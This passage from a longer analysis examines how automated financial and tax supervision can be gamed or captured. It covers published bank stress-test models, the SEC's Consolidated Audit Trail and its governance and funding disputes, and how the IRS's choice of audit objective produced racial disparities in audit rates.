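Suppose a published model predicts that banks will lose 6% of their office loans in a recession and 3% of their warehouse loans, but the true figure for both is 5%. A bank that moves $10 billion from offices to warehouses reduces its predicted losses by $300 million, but its real risk stays the same. If many banks do this, they all become exposed to a collapse in warehouse prices. A bank that didn't know the two percentages would find it much harder to reduce its predicted losses this way, though it could learn something about them from its results each year.

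Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists who study AI in financial regulation, have argued that banks can game an AI supervisor because its responses are predictable. A human examiner may notice an odd rush into warehouses and ask about it, even if no rule mentions warehouses. A fixed program responds the same way each time, so a bank can look for whatever it misses, and a bank with a copy of the program can test thousands of portfolios before choosing one. Random changes to the program would make this harder but would also bring back the unexplained swings in capital that banks complained about.

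Secrecy creates its own problems for enforcement. A mistake or a favour in a secret model can last for years because the people it harms can't identify it. If an official lowered the predicted loss for a type of loan that one bank holds in large amounts, other banks would see only that their competitor had done well. A bank could also gain an advantage by hiring someone who knew the model's secrets. No evidence shows that Federal Reserve staff have altered a model to favour a bank or taken its secrets to a new employer, but outsiders had few ways to check.

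Publication makes such a favour easier to detect, but it also lets companies see which numbers to lobby over. For a bank with $100 billion of credit-card loans, cutting the predicted loss rate by one percentage point lowers predicted losses by $1 billion. The bank can afford to pay economists to argue for that cut, while the public is unlikely to organise against it, as Olson's theory predicts.

Even honest comments from banks can bias a model. Suppose a model covers ten types of loan of equal size. It overestimates losses by one point on five of them and underestimates losses by one point on the other five, so the errors cancel out across the industry. Banks have good reason to report only the overestimates, and can support them with sound evidence. If the Federal Reserve corrects only the errors that banks report, each correction will be justified, but the model will end up underestimating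 losses by half a point on average. A public comment process therefore needs someone with the data and the motive to look for errors that favour banks, such as a research team inside the agency or outside economists.

The harm from secrecy depends on how supervisors use the model's output. In Brazil, a mistaken alert may lead only to an exchange of emails with the bank, and the supervisors who receive the alert can discover the mistake. Keeping the alert rules confidential seems reasonable there, as long as an independent auditor can inspect them. A stress test directly sets a requirement that may cost a bank billions of dollars, so the bank has a stronger claim to see the calculation and contest it.

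Timing can also limit gaming. If the test uses the loans a bank held before the year's scenario became public, the bank can't rearrange them to suit that scenario. It can still adapt over several years to features of the model that stay the same. Publishing each model only after its last use would reduce that problem, but banks then couldn't contest a requirement before it took effect.

An early test of the new process has begun. Along with the final rules, the Federal Reserve asked for comments within 60 days on how it predicts banks' non-interest income, such as fees. According to Bao, it wants the model to reflect differences between banks' businesses more closely. A change could correct an error, but it could also favour banks that earn a lot from fees. If the Federal Reserve publishes the old and new versions along with the comments, researchers can see which banks asked for a change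 and how much capital the change saved them.

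## Market surveillance in the United States

American regulators can trace almost any order for a listed share or option from the moment a customer places it until it trades or lapses. These records are more reliable than the loan estimates that bank supervisors use. Software finds many of the suspicious trades, but people choose which ones to pursue. Even with these records, the SEC filed 40% fewer enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 than it had two years earlier.

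### From an order to an investigation

The banker's brother-in-law made $200,000 by buying options on a takeover target two days before the announcement. His order went through a broker to an options exchange. The exchange is a self-regulatory organisation, which means the law requires it to police its own members. Exchanges therefore earn fees from the trading they police. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers, is also a self-regulatory organisation.

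Each exchange runs programs that check its own record of orders and raise alerts for patterns such as spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders he means to cancel. Exchanges write some of these programs, buy others from vendors, and pay FINRA to do part of the surveillance. Managers at the exchange or FINRA decide how sensitive the alerts should be, under the SEC's supervision.

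One exchange sees only part of the market. If the brother-in-law split his purchase between two brokers and three exchanges, each exchange might see a small, unremarkable order. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades, combines records from exchanges and brokers. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), they report every step in an order's life, including routing, changes, cancellation and execution. Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and the CAT links these identifiers and assigns one number to the whole chain. It also gives each customer a code, so a regulator can find the same buyer's trades at every broker.

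The code does not reveal who the buyer is. Largely because of concerns about privacy and hacking, the SEC let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in February 2025, then ended the collection of customer details altogether in January 2026. An investigator who wants a name must now ask the broker, usually through a system called electronic blue sheets. FINRA owns the system that SEC staff use for these requests and licenses it to them.

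Blue sheets contain a customer's name, address and employer, but they cover only completed trades. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) also covers cancelled orders, but without names. An investigator therefore has to suspect a trade before learning that the trader is related to someone who knew about a takeover, and a program can no longer search the whole CAT database for such relatives.

FINRA can discipline a broker but not a broker's customer, so its analysts refer suspicious trades to the SEC. The SEC also looks for them itself. One of its tools, ARTEMIS, searches past trading records for people who repeatedly buy just before market-moving news. Another, MIDAS, collects price feeds from the exchanges but can't follow an order from start to finish.

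The SEC also has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI). Lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm that defends companies against the SEC, predict in *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) that the office will spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review. They expect companies to receive more frequent and more targeted requests, with shorter deadlines.

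An alert or referral becomes a case only when enforcement staff open one. Staff need a formal order of investigation to compel testimony or documents. In 2009 the commissioners let the enforcement director issue these orders, but in March 2025 they took the power back. After that, staff who wanted to subpoena the brother-in-law's phone records first had to persuade the politically appointed commissioners to issue an order.

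| Step | Who owns the data | Who supplies the software | Who sets priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange alerts | The exchange | The exchange, FINRA or another vendor | Exchange managers, under SEC supervision |
| FINRA alerts | FINRA and the exchanges | Mostly FINRA | FINRA managers, under SEC supervision |
| CAT | The exchanges and FINRA, jointly | FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary | A committee of the owners, within SEC rules |
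| Customer names | The brokers | FINRA | The investigator who asks |
| SEC analytics | The SEC, using data from the sources above | SEC staff and contractors | The SEC's chairman and senior staff |
| Opening a case | The SEC | None | Enforcement staff, their director and the commissioners |

The SEC owns little in the top rows of this table but controls almost everything in the bottom rows. If an exchange set its alerts too loosely to catch a valuable customer, it could not hide the trades, because the SEC and FINRA can query the same records. Nobody outside the SEC has a comparable check on its decision not to open a case, although the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

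### An audit trail that began in a settlement

The first of these databases was created in response to something close to capture. In 1996 the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to enforce the rules against Nasdaq dealers. SEC investigators found that the dealers had too much influence over the association's regulatory work. As part of the settlement, the association had to build an electronic record of orders in Nasdaq shares. A group of options exchanges accepted a similar obligation in 2000.

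These records covered separate parts of the market, and combining them was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC therefore adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges replaced their first vendor, Thesys, with FINRA in 2019. They did not report the CAT complete until July 2024.

The 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million.

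### Votes and bills

The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT in equal shares through a joint company. A committee in which each owner has one vote makes most decisions. Many exchanges belong to the same corporate group, which gives the group one vote for each exchange it owns. In 2025, four groups held 21 of the 27 votes, according to a letter from FINRA's lawyers that the SEC cited.

On the SEC's list of members, Cboe and Nasdaq had six exchanges each, the New York Stock Exchange group had five and MIAX had four. A simple majority required 14 votes, so Cboe and Nasdaq could reach it with either of the other two groups. FINRA, which polices brokers across the whole market and whose subsidiary runs the database, had one vote. If each exchange group had been given one vote, the four groups would have had four of the ten votes.

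Brokers have no vote. They sit on an advisory committee, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, says the voting members have "completely ignored" that committee's recommendations. Giving brokers a vote would be difficult, because a federal appeals court held in 2022 that securities law allows only self-regulatory organisations to vote on the committees that run such plans.

The brokers' complaint is mainly about money. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the CAT's costs equally among three groups: the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers acting for buyers, and the brokers acting for sellers. Each group's share of a $156 million budget would be $52 million. But the exchanges could pass their share on to their members, who are brokers, so brokers could have ended up paying the full $156 million, while those who voted on the system's design paid nothing.

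Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, challenged the formula in court. In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit set aside the SEC's order. The judges found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges shift their whole share to brokers and had relied on an outdated cost analysis. They did not rule that the CAT itself was unlawful.

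In March 2026 the SEC approved a new formula that kept the split in thirds but barred the exchanges from adding a fee to pass on their share directly. Brokers have to pay only until the end of March 2028, because the SEC did not want to settle the funding permanently while it was reviewing the whole system. The American Securities Association and others went back to the Eleventh Circuit within days.

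This litigation affected every investigation that uses the CAT, though none of it concerned a particular suspicious trade. If a court had cut off the funding with nothing to replace it, cross-market surveillance would have shrunk for every firm at once. A dispute over who pays can therefore disable surveillance, even when the parties only want to pay less.

### The plan for direct SEC control

In August 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins proposed in a letter to replace this arrangement. Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool* reported that the SEC was considering scrapping the CAT in its existing form and directly overseeing trading across the exchanges. Roland (2026) wrote in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* that the plan involved repealing the 2012 rule, changing the funding, and checking whether the SEC had the resources to take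 over.

A formal proposal followed on 20 November. According to Randall (2026), *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*, exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as now, but to the SEC or a body it designates. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. Randall also reports that the plan is meant to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. That would be about two-thirds of the audit trail's 2026 budget, unless the figure includes savings the SEC has already made.

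The industry supports direct SEC control. SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers, had asked for it in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, which attributes insular decisions and cost overruns to the existing governance. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that SIFMA welcomed the November proposal. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the exchange MEMX among those who had also supported funding through Congress. Comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027.

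Firms facing a bill of more than $150 million a year have a reason to want Congress to pay it. They may save less than it appears, because the SEC recovers its budget through a fee on securities sales, which brokers usually pass on to customers. The larger change is that legislators would set the budget under the proposal, whereas exchanges now set it, subject to SEC rules.

That gives Congress a new way to control enforcement. Suppose the system costs $100 million a year and Congress provides $70 million. The SEC would have to drop something, and options quotes would be a tempting choice. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of options quotes on the public feed rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Dropping many of them would save a lot of storage but make spoofing in options harder to detect. The traders who send those quotes would benefit, and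 the change would look like a routine administrative decision.

On the other hand, the SEC regulates the firms that now own the database. Moving the database to the SEC would stop those firms from using their votes to shape it. The move would also make one agency answerable for failures that the 29 current owners and their vendor can blame on one another.

Whether the change makes capture easier depends largely on who can search the data. If FINRA and the exchanges can still search all of it, they can notice patterns that SEC staff overlook or choose to ignore. If the SEC keeps the full database to itself, it becomes the only body that can follow an order across markets. According to Legis1, Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access among the self-regulators. SIFMA suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could keep running the system, in which case FINRA would remain the vendor but lose its vote.

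The American Securities Association also welcomed the proposal, although its president, Chris Iacovella, had long objected to the CAT as a "honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to warrantless government surveillance. Direct government ownership does not obviously resolve that objection. The earlier removal of names addresses it better, because an official who wanted to examine a political opponent's trades would have to ask a broker for the customer's identity, which would leave a record outside the SEC.

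### Nasdaq's software at the CFTC

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil. It is much smaller than the SEC. In August 2025 it announced that it would adopt surveillance software from Nasdaq to replace a system from the 1990s. The software raises alerts automatically and compares activity across markets.

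Nasdaq is a well-established supplier of such software, and it also runs exchanges. Most of them trade shares and options under the SEC's supervision, so the CFTC has not simply hired a company it regulates to watch that company's own markets. But Nasdaq has an interest in some of the futures the CFTC oversees, because it licenses its Nasdaq-100 index to CME Group, the largest American futures exchange operator, which lists futures on it.

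Nasdaq also sells surveillance software to banks and brokers, which use it to monitor their own traders. A trading firm with a similar program could test on its own copy whether a strategy produces an alert. This would help the firm most if the CFTC used the default settings. If CFTC staff set their own thresholds and keep them confidential, the firm learns which patterns the software looks for but not the levels that trigger an alert. Nothing suggests that Nasdaq has favoured anyone. Many regulators that cannot afford to build their own systems would get better detection from a vendor than from outdated software.

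CFTC Chairman Michael Selig wants the agency to do more of the work itself. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports on an October 2026 speech in Washington in which he described the agency's use of AI. He also discussed whether the rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis had gone "too far" and his plans for new crypto rules. Building the software in-house would shift some influence over what the CFTC detects from Nasdaq to the chairman, who would also be deciding which rules the software should enforce.

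Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that other market regulators are using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

American regulators bought surveillance tools while losing staff. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in 2025 that the agency had gone from about 5,000 employees to about 4,200 in a year. The CFTC, which had roughly 700 employees in 2024, also shrank. Software can make up for some of these losses in detecting misconduct, because it can review far more trades than any analyst. It is less help later, when someone has to question a suspect, persuade his broker to cooperate and argue the case before a judge.

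### Fewer cases with better tools

The SEC (2026) reported on 10 November that it had filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. It also obtained orders for $1.095 billion in penalties and repayment of illegal profits with interest. WilmerHale compared the results with those of the two previous years.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
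| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Monetary relief ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion ($2.7 billion adjusted) | $1.095 billion ($860 million adjusted) |
| Civil penalties | $2.1 billion | $7.2 billion ($1.3 billion adjusted) | $343 million |
| Money returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |
| Whistleblower awards | $255 million | $60 million | More than $158 million |

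The adjusted figures leave out money that courts treated as already paid in other cases and, for 2025, some unusually large judgments. By these figures, monetary relief fell 68% between 2025 and 2026. Comparisons with 2024 also need care, because more than half of that year's $8.2 billion came from a single judgment against the crypto company Terraform Labs.

The number of actions is an imperfect measure of detection. Of the 348 actions, 113 were follow-on proceedings, which require little detection because they seek to bar or suspend people from the industry on the basis of an earlier conviction or court order. The other 235 were standalone cases, down 45% from 431 in fiscal 2024, so the decline was not limited to follow-on cases.

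Atkins argues that actions and penalties are not the "most telling measures" of success, and that the SEC should judge itself by how well it protects investors and punishes wrongdoers. He is partly right. In fiscal 2024 the SEC fined more than 70 firms for failing to keep employees' text messages and similar records, which raised the number of actions without catching much fraud. In 2026 the SEC charged at least one individual in two-thirds of its standalone cases and returned nearly three times as much money to investors as the year before. But much of the money returned in any year comes from older cases, so the amount is a poor measure of current enforcement.

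Senator Elizabeth Warren and the advocacy group Better Markets have criticised the SEC under Atkins for retreating from enforcement and leaving investors exposed. The agency rejects both the number of cases and the size of penalties as measures of success. "Protecting investors" is a better goal than filing 500 cases, but without those measures outsiders can't easily tell whether the SEC has met it.

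Critics have also pointed to cases that the SEC abandoned after finding what it believed was a violation. In February 2025, before Atkins arrived, the SEC dropped its suit against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange. It said that it was reforming its approach to the industry and that the decision did not reflect a view of the merits. Coinbase had given $1 million to President Trump's inauguration fund. The company had also argued for years, publicly and in court, that the SEC was misapplying the law, and the two Republican commissioners who then formed the majority had agreed with much of that argument before the gift. Better surveillance software would not have changed the outcome, because the SEC already had its evidence.

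The overall fall in cases does not show capture. A 43-day government shutdown began on the first day of fiscal 2026 and kept most SEC staff from working. The agency had lost experienced lawyers, and a change of leadership usually slows new cases for a while. Firms may also have broken fewer rules, or the SEC may have dropped weak cases it should never have started. Critics would need evidence about particular cases to meet the two-part test for capture.

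An agency's capacity to detect violations does not determine how much it enforces. Suppose software flags 1,000 suspicious trades a year, staff investigate 20% of them, and half of those investigations lead to charges. That makes 100 cases. If better software flags 2,000 trades but staff investigate only 8%, and half of those investigations still lead to charges, the number of cases falls to 80. The number of alerts alone is therefore a misleading measure of enforcement.

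The SEC's leaders influence what share of possible cases its staff open. Lawyers at WilmerHale read the annual results, and a speech that evening by the enforcement director, David Woodcock, partly as messages to staff about which cases to open. His priorities include fraud, market manipulation, insider trading and harm to small investors. The lawyers expect the number of cases to rise again because the leadership regards 2026 as a starting point. Neither the earlier fall in cases nor a later rise would prove that capture had grown or receded.

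### The president and the commissioners

Congress gave the SEC and the CFTC five commissioners each and allowed no more than three from the same party, a limit meant to keep enforcement from depending on one party. The president chooses each agency's chairman. At the SEC, the chairman supervises the staff and controls most spending, so a president can redirect the analytics office by choosing a chairman who shares the president's priorities.

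The power to dismiss commissioners goes further. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust agency, except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Lawyers long assumed that SEC commissioners had the same protection. The Court decided a case on that assumption in 2010, although neither the securities statute nor the commodities statute states it.

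President Trump tested the 1935 ruling in March 2025 by dismissing Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming any of those grounds. That September the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. Slaughter could rely on a clause in the FTC's statute that the SEC's and CFTC's statutes lack. The reasoning behind a victory for the president therefore covers members of those two agencies too, while a victory for Slaughter leaves open whether courts should read the clause into their statutes.

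Trump has other ways to direct these agencies. In February 2025 he ordered independent regulators, including the SEC, to submit their major rules for White House review and to follow his and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. That interpretation can determine what surveillance software should look for. If the government decides that a type of crypto token is not a security, the SEC has no reason to scan trading in it for violations of securities law.

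Supporters of presidential control argue that voters can hold a president responsible for enforcement, but not commissioners he can't dismiss. Regulators independent of politicians may also be more exposed to the industry, as Veltrop and de Haan pointed out about bank supervisors. A president who changes enforcement priorities after winning an election isn't necessarily capturing the agency.

It is hard to find out when he is. Commissioners from the other party can read the staff's recommendations, vote against closing a case and publish their reasons. They are some of the best-placed witnesses to an improper instruction, but a president who can dismiss them at will can remove them before they object. *SEC top five* (2026), by the accounting firm EY, observed that Atkins and his fellow commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda shared similar views on regulation, which could speed up rulemaking.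 Peirce's term has expired, and she must leave around the end of 2026. At the CFTC, Selig was the only commissioner when he took office in December 2025.

Ownership of the CAT therefore matters more than the dispute over its costs suggests. At present, if a chairman ignored suspicious trading by a president's ally, the exchanges and FINRA would still have the records, and their analysts could discipline the ally's broker or take the evidence to prosecutors. Under the November proposal, the same chairman would control the database, draft its budget request and decide who else could search it.

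## How the choice of objective changes who is audited by the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, and the software that chooses most of its audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers doesn't use it. Yet the IRS has audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of this gap comes from the software's objective, which is mainly to find wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. The IRS's software was doing what the agency wanted, whereas staff at Madagascar's main port had to tamper with the software there to steer cases.

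### How the IRS selects returns

The IRS audited about 780,000 of the roughly 148 million individual returns that Americans filed for 2014, or 0.53%. These figures come from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included economists from the IRS and the Treasury. Some audit programmes rank returns by the total tax that filers may have under-reported, and examiners then decide which items to question. Others look for one kind of error. The IRS also audits a small random sample almost line by line to learn how accurate returns are in general.

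In recent years, at least 40% of individual audits have been of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax a worker owes, the government pays the worker the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a family with three or more children. To count, a child must be related to the claimant and live with them for more than half the year. Official estimates suggest that about a quarter of payments are improper. A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited claims. It scores returns using tax, custody and birth records, and no examiner reviews its selections.

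These audits are cheap for the IRS because it conducts 94% of them by mail. It asks for proof on a few points and generally disallows the credit if nothing arrives by the deadline. In two-thirds of cases it holds the refund until the audit ends. Auditing a claim costs the IRS about $23 in staff time, or about $370 if the return includes substantial business income. Elzayn and colleagues cite estimates that an average mail audit takes the taxpayer 30 hours and costs them $643 in time and expenses. They also warn that people who fail to reply may still be entitled to the credit.

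### Four invented returns

Suppose the IRS can audit two of the four invented returns below, and its predictions are perfectly accurate. The expected tax owed is the chance of an error multiplied by the tax owed if there is one.

| Invented return | Chance of any error | Tax owed if there is an error | Expected tax owed | Rank by chance of error | Rank by expected tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
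| Cleaner claiming a nephew | 80% | $3,000 | $2,400 | 1 | 4 |
| Cook claiming two children | 70% | $4,000 | $2,800 | 2 | 3 |
| Roofer paid partly in cash | 40% | $20,000 | $8,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Consultant with large deductions | 25% | $30,000 | $7,500 | 4 | 2 |

An honest official could defend any of three objectives for choosing whom to audit. If the objective is to find as many errors as possible, the IRS chooses the cleaner and the cook, and can expect to find 1.5 errors and $5,200 in tax. If it is to find as much tax as possible, the IRS chooses the roofer and the consultant, and can expect to find 0.65 errors and $15,500. If it is to find the most tax per dollar of staff time, the IRS again chooses the cleaner and the cook, because their audits cost $23 each and find more than $100 for every dollar spent, compared with about $20 for the other two.

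In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) studied how the income groups the IRS audits depend on whether it selects returns by the likelihood of underpaid tax or by the amount. According to Elzayn and colleagues, that choice does not explain the racial gap in audits, which depends more on which errors the IRS counts. If the IRS counted only wrongly claimed credits, it would not select a consultant who claimed none, however much tax she owed.

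### Measuring a gap in data that omit race

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 0.12 to 0.88. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common, and an address in that neighbourhood four times as common. The method multiplies the odds by 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which gives a probability of about 77%. It assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is not quite true.

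The researchers estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with similar names and neighbourhoods. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1. It overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods are also linked to something else that leads to audits, such as poverty.

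The researchers checked both methods by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Each method erred in the expected direction, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others according to the lower estimate, and 1.71% and 0.36% according to the higher one. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. The researchers found similar gaps in other years between 2010 and 2018. The journal version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), reports the same range.

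Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit more often than others, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates in the researchers' main calculation. Most of the gap is between Black claimants and other claimants. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 2.99% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. Larger errors on Black claimants' returns don't explain the difference, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had under-reported similar amounts.

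### Changing only the objective

Ordinary audits can't show what a different objective would have found, because they reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose. Elzayn and colleagues therefore used the results of nearly 72,000 random audits. Using the returns that claimed the credit, they trained one model to predict wrongly claimed credits and another to predict all under-reported tax. Both models used largely the same information as the IRS. For each model, the researchers selected the 1.45% of returns with the highest predictions, to match the real audit rate for claimants. They also ranked the returns by the errors auditors had found, to see which returns would be selected under each objective if predictions were perfect.

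| How returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Under-reported tax found per year | Audit cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted total under-reported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
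| Perfect knowledge of total under-reported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

Changing the objective from credits to total tax reverses the gap. With the prediction models, the audit rate for Black claimants falls from 2.6 times that of other claimants to about a quarter of it. The reversal also occurs with perfect knowledge, so even in a system that made no mistakes, the objective would determine which group is audited more.

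The two objectives select returns with different kinds of error. With perfect knowledge, 80% of the returns selected for wrongly claimed credits included a child the filer could not claim, and 86% of those selected for total tax under-reported business income. In the random sample, auditors found errors about children on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that fewer Black parents are married, and the rules bar people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child. The claimants hiding the most business income, some of whom only appear poor enough for the credit, were disproportionately not Black. The size of the credit limits how much anyone can overclaim, but hidden income has no such limit.

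Inaccurate predictions also contributed to the gap. If the IRS had perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits, the gap would be 1.1 percentage points instead of about 2. Birth records, which the IRS uses to check family relationships, lacked the father's name for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns and 37% on other claimants' returns. The IRS may therefore find it harder to verify a Black father's valid claim.

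On these estimates, audits aimed at total tax would find $1.8 billion more a year for another $121 million in audit costs, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. If examiners needed as much time as they spend on the random audits, the return would be about $6. Some of this money would never reach the Treasury because of appeals and unpaid debts, which the estimates ignore. The IRS would also need more examiners who can check business accounts. The $13 million spent on the credit audits would pay for only about a tenth as many of the more expensive audits.

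The IRS's formula is confidential, so the simulation only approximates it. The approximation seems good, because the model that targeted credits produced nearly the same gap as the real audits.

### Whether this is capture

The two-part test for capture requires both harm to the public and influence by the interest that benefits. Whether the public is harmed is debatable. Focusing audits on tax credits leaves more tax unpaid and delays poor families' refunds, but it also stops improper payments at low cost before the money leaves the Treasury.

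Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate to a 1997 deal, in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. The deal was an open political bargain, and there is no good evidence that business owners who hide income influenced it, although they benefit from it. Congress does not require the IRS to put errors in credits ahead of other errors, so the agency could choose differently.

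The software's objective determines who is audited, whatever the motive for choosing it. A controller who sets the software to look only for errors in tax credit claims spares every business owner who claims no credit, and none of their files records a favour. If someone had chosen that objective to protect business owners, the audits would look the same as they do now.

Few outsiders could tell which objective the IRS was using, because it keeps its selection methods secret so that taxpayers can't game them. Elzayn and colleagues could study these methods because the IRS explained them and supplied tax data, but even they could not publish which details lead to an audit. A claimant can appeal against the result of an audit but can't see whom the IRS chose not to audit. Automation did make the objective easier to test, because researchers could rerun a similar selection with a different objective,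 which they could not have done with the private judgements of hundreds of examiners.

### The IRS's response

Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, responded to the study in a May 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. He wrote that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. He said the IRS was considering switching its focus from credit overclaims to "broader tax issues".

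In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had validated the general findings. It promised to cut mail audits of several refundable credits substantially in fiscal 2024 and to pursue more wealthy individuals, large partnerships and corporations. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It was testing two other ways of selecting cases and promised to publish the results, but it did not commit to a new objective in the letter. Werfel later said the IRS had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of these audits and had changed the selection criteria, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

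### Software, staff cuts and political direction

The plan to audit wealthier taxpayers depended on extra money. Congress gave the IRS about $79 billion in 2022 but later took back or blocked about two-thirds of it, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The IRS also cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026) reports that the agency made more than 4,000 hires in 2026, but its headcount barely changed. By May 2026 it had lost nearly a third of its audit staff, according to Money (2026). CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. With too few examiners, the IRS has more reason to use cheap mail audits, though these figures don't show that it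 has returned to them.

Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for the lost staff, according to TIGTA (2025), the inspector general for the IRS. GAO counted 126 AI projects at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 reported in 2022. Some of the 126 help select audits, and the IRS could withhold 65 from public reporting because they were sensitive or still research. The agency's internal list also left out several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. One research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

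One of the IRS's newer tools is the Selection and Analytic Platform from Palantir, a data-analysis company that also supplies the agency's criminal investigators. FindLaw describes the platform as a pilot meant to identify the "highest-value" cases for audit. A contract record on HigherGov shows a March 2026 award worth up to $2.25 million. "Highest-value" could mean the most tax owed, the most tax per dollar of staff time or the largest wrongly claimed credit, and each definition would lead the IRS to audit different people.

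Political leaders have also influenced the agency's priorities, as they have at the SEC. In 2025 the IRS diverted criminal investigators to immigration enforcement, and by June 2026 they were returning to tax crime (Cohn, *IRS Criminal Investigation refocuses on priorities*, 2026). In November The New York Times reported that the IRS had opened at least four criminal cases as part of the Trump administration's campaign against left-wing groups. The investigations followed a directive that President Trump issued after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk (Walker, *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*, 2026). The pages of the internal memo that the newspaper saw did not name the subjects (Political Wire, *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*, 2026), so outsiders can't judge whether the cases have merit.

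Nothing in these reports suggests that software chose the groups. Political interference can also work through human investigators, although Brookings' *Nonpartisanship* credits the IRS's reliance on career civil servants with long protecting the agency from it. Federal law makes it a crime for a president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. An instruction to change the software's selection criteria would not name a taxpayer, so the ban would not clearly cover it, even if most of the people selected supported the other party.

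## Government anti-corruption systems in Albania and China

The governments of Albania and China have turned to software to reduce corruption among their own officials. The people who run such a system or can shut it down may be among those it is meant to monitor. Albania's prime minister has promised that an AI system will keep public contracts free of corruption, but the leaders of the agency that built it are under investigation over rigged contracts. A newspaper reported that some local authorities in China had shut down a program that was catching corrupt officials.

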